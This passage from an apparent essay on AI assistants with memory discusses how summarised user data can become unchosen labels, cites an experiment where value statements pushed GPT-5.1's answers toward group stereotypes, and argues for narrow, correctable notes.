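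The same precaution could be useful for assistants that remember their users. Questions, stated values and past choices all produce personal data, some of it about religion or health, which a company has to store. To save space, the assistant may summarize it, and a summary such as "traditional" or "individualist" is a new label that the user never chose. In the small memory experiment described earlier, adding true statements about people's values moved GPT-5.1's answers even closer to the centre of their groups. Narrow notes should reduce this problem, though these studies didn't test them in an assistant's memory. "Turned down a Friday dinner to mend her bicycle" supports fewer wrong conclusions about Mari than "individualist" does, and she could easily correct it if it were wrong.
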